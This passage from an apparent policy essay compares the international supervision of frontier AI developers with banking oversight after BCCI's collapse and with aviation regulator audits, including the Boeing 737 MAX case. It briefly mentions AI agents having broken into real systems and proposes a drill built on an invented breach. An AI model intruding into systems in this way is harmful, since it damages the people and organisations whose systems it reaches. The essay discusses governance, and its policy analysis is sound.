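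In the example, this raises the cost of complying from 5 to most of what the developers hope to earn. Access to AI customers worth 25 could not outweigh that, so the coalition would need to threaten trade in general. Its members would then be risking far more than a technology deal, and Canada would be badly placed to take part because it depends heavily on American buyers. People who accept the plan's premise, that superintelligence could destroy every country, may still think the trade risk is worth taking. The idea has some support in Canada. According to AI Governance Tracker, Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois members of parliament have signed a statement asking Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligent AI.

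A coalition might get better leverage from the supply of chips. Belfield points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. One of those companies, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. But ASML depends on American components, and the US government has already influenced Dutch export policy. The Netherlands could probably withhold machines from the American supply chain only once, and would do itself serious harm by doing so.

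### Bank supervisors and the BCCI collapse

Governments have faced a similar problem with banks that are based in one country and take deposits in many. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, the central banks of the leading industrial countries set up a committee of supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. Its members agree on standards and each applies them through its own country's law, because the committee has no legal power.

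In 1975 the committee published the Concordat, a set of principles for dividing the supervision of an international bank between its home supervisor and those of the host countries where it operates. The aim was to leave no foreign branch or subsidiary unsupervised. In 1982 the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed, and its Luxembourg holding company turned out to have no effective supervisor. The committee revised the Concordat the next year so that a home supervisor would oversee a banking group as a whole.

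The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) got round this arrangement by having no real home country. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. It operated in about 70 countries. Luxembourg was formally responsible for supervising BCCI but had very little of its business, and until 1987 different accounting firms audited the two main banks. Supervisors from several countries then formed a group to share what they knew, but no member had full responsibility and the fraud continued. Supervisors closed BCCI in July 1991, in a coordinated operation across several countries. It owed its depositors billions of dollars.

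The committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards that gave host authorities more power. A capable home authority must supervise every international bank as a whole. Both the home and host authorities must consent before the bank opens an office abroad, and the host may collect information from it. If the host finds that these conditions aren't met, it can restrict the bank or keep it out. A 1991 US law had already made the quality of home supervision a test for foreign banks.

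Australia could likewise ask whether a competent authority supervises an AI developer in its home country. American developers currently have no such supervision, at least at the federal level, so under the banking rule Australia could refuse them entry. But that would exclude most of the world's best models, whereas the United States gave up very little by excluding a bank like BCCI. It would be more realistic to require developers without adequate supervision at home to admit the coalition's evaluators, and to let other developers rely on their home authority's findings.

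The Basel committee included the main home countries of international banks from the start, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany. A coalition of countries that import AI would be building the host countries' half of such a system without the home countries. The collapse of the bank BCCI suggests that the coalition should avoid having several institutes that each see part of a developer's work while none is responsible for the whole. It could name one institute to lead on each developer and require that institute to warn the others.

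### Auditing aviation authorities

Aviation shows how countries can check one another's regulators. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept the certificates another country issues to its aircraft and pilots if that country meets the minimum international standards. For decades, nobody systematically checked whether countries met those standards.

The United States began assessing foreign countries' aviation authorities, rather than each airline, in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. If an authority falls short, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, started voluntary audits of national authorities in 1996 and made them compulsory in 1999. ICAO can't ground an airline, but when it publicised a serious concern about Thailand in 2015,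 Japan and South Korea stopped new flights by Thai airlines, and Thailand overhauled its authority. ICAO withdrew the warning two years later.

The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Other countries relied on the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the most respected authorities in the world, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators traced both partly to software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, European authorities followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. European regulators carried out their own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA did.

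Countries that import AI can take some encouragement from the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which other countries grounded before the American regulator did. But they could do so because they controlled their own airports and airspace, and they acted only after 346 people had died in two crashes.

Frontier AI lacks several things that made the aviation system work. An aircraft has to land in a country to do business there, but a model can harm people in a country where nobody sells it, and no authority can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. ICAO's auditors checked against detailed standards built up from decades of accidents, while AI evaluators still disagree about what counts as passing a test. Airlines want landing rights as much as countries want their flights, so each government has something to bargain with. Countries that import AI have much less to offer developers.

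AI should be easier to oversee internationally than aviation or banking in one respect, because there are far fewer companies to cover. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten of the largest. A few good institutes could examine all of them, provided the companies or their home governments allowed it.

### Before a crisis or after one

Chatham House's view that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis fits the history of banking and aviation fairly well. Governments set up the Basel committee after one bank failure and strengthened its rules after two more, and the United States started assessing foreign aviation authorities after a plane crash near New York. The Call also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems, but the damage was limited and governments responded with a modest text.

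Waiting for a crisis is risky because the crisis may be the harm that cooperation was supposed to prevent. A frightened government may also act alone and in a hurry, as the US Commerce Department did in June. The better reply to Chatham House is that governments can prepare shared tests and reporting channels without a binding agreement. Bank supervisors could close BCCI in several countries at once partly because they had been in contact for years, even though they had used that contact poorly. ICAO began voluntary audits three years before compulsory ones, so the compulsory programme could build on them.

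Some of this preparation has begun. The Network has run joint tests, and the Paris signatories want to build on its work. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the Call as "just a call to action", but also as a promising sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement, and Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants to host an AI summit as soon as possible, though her government did not sign in Paris.

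Even with preparation, other governments can only warn their citizens and close their own markets if the developer and the US government reject a shared finding of danger. Voluntary arrangements may also give politicians an excuse to put off harder decisions. Leicht's complaint that diplomacy takes people away from domestic defences also applies to some extent, though much less to a reporting channel, which helps a country defend itself, than to a treaty.

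The Paris signatories could test their preparations fairly cheaply with a drill. A developer would report an invented breach like the one at the Medicare portal, and the signatories would time how long the report takes to reach a minister in each country, including some that have no AI safety institute. In the real case, the report took 92 days to reach a minister.
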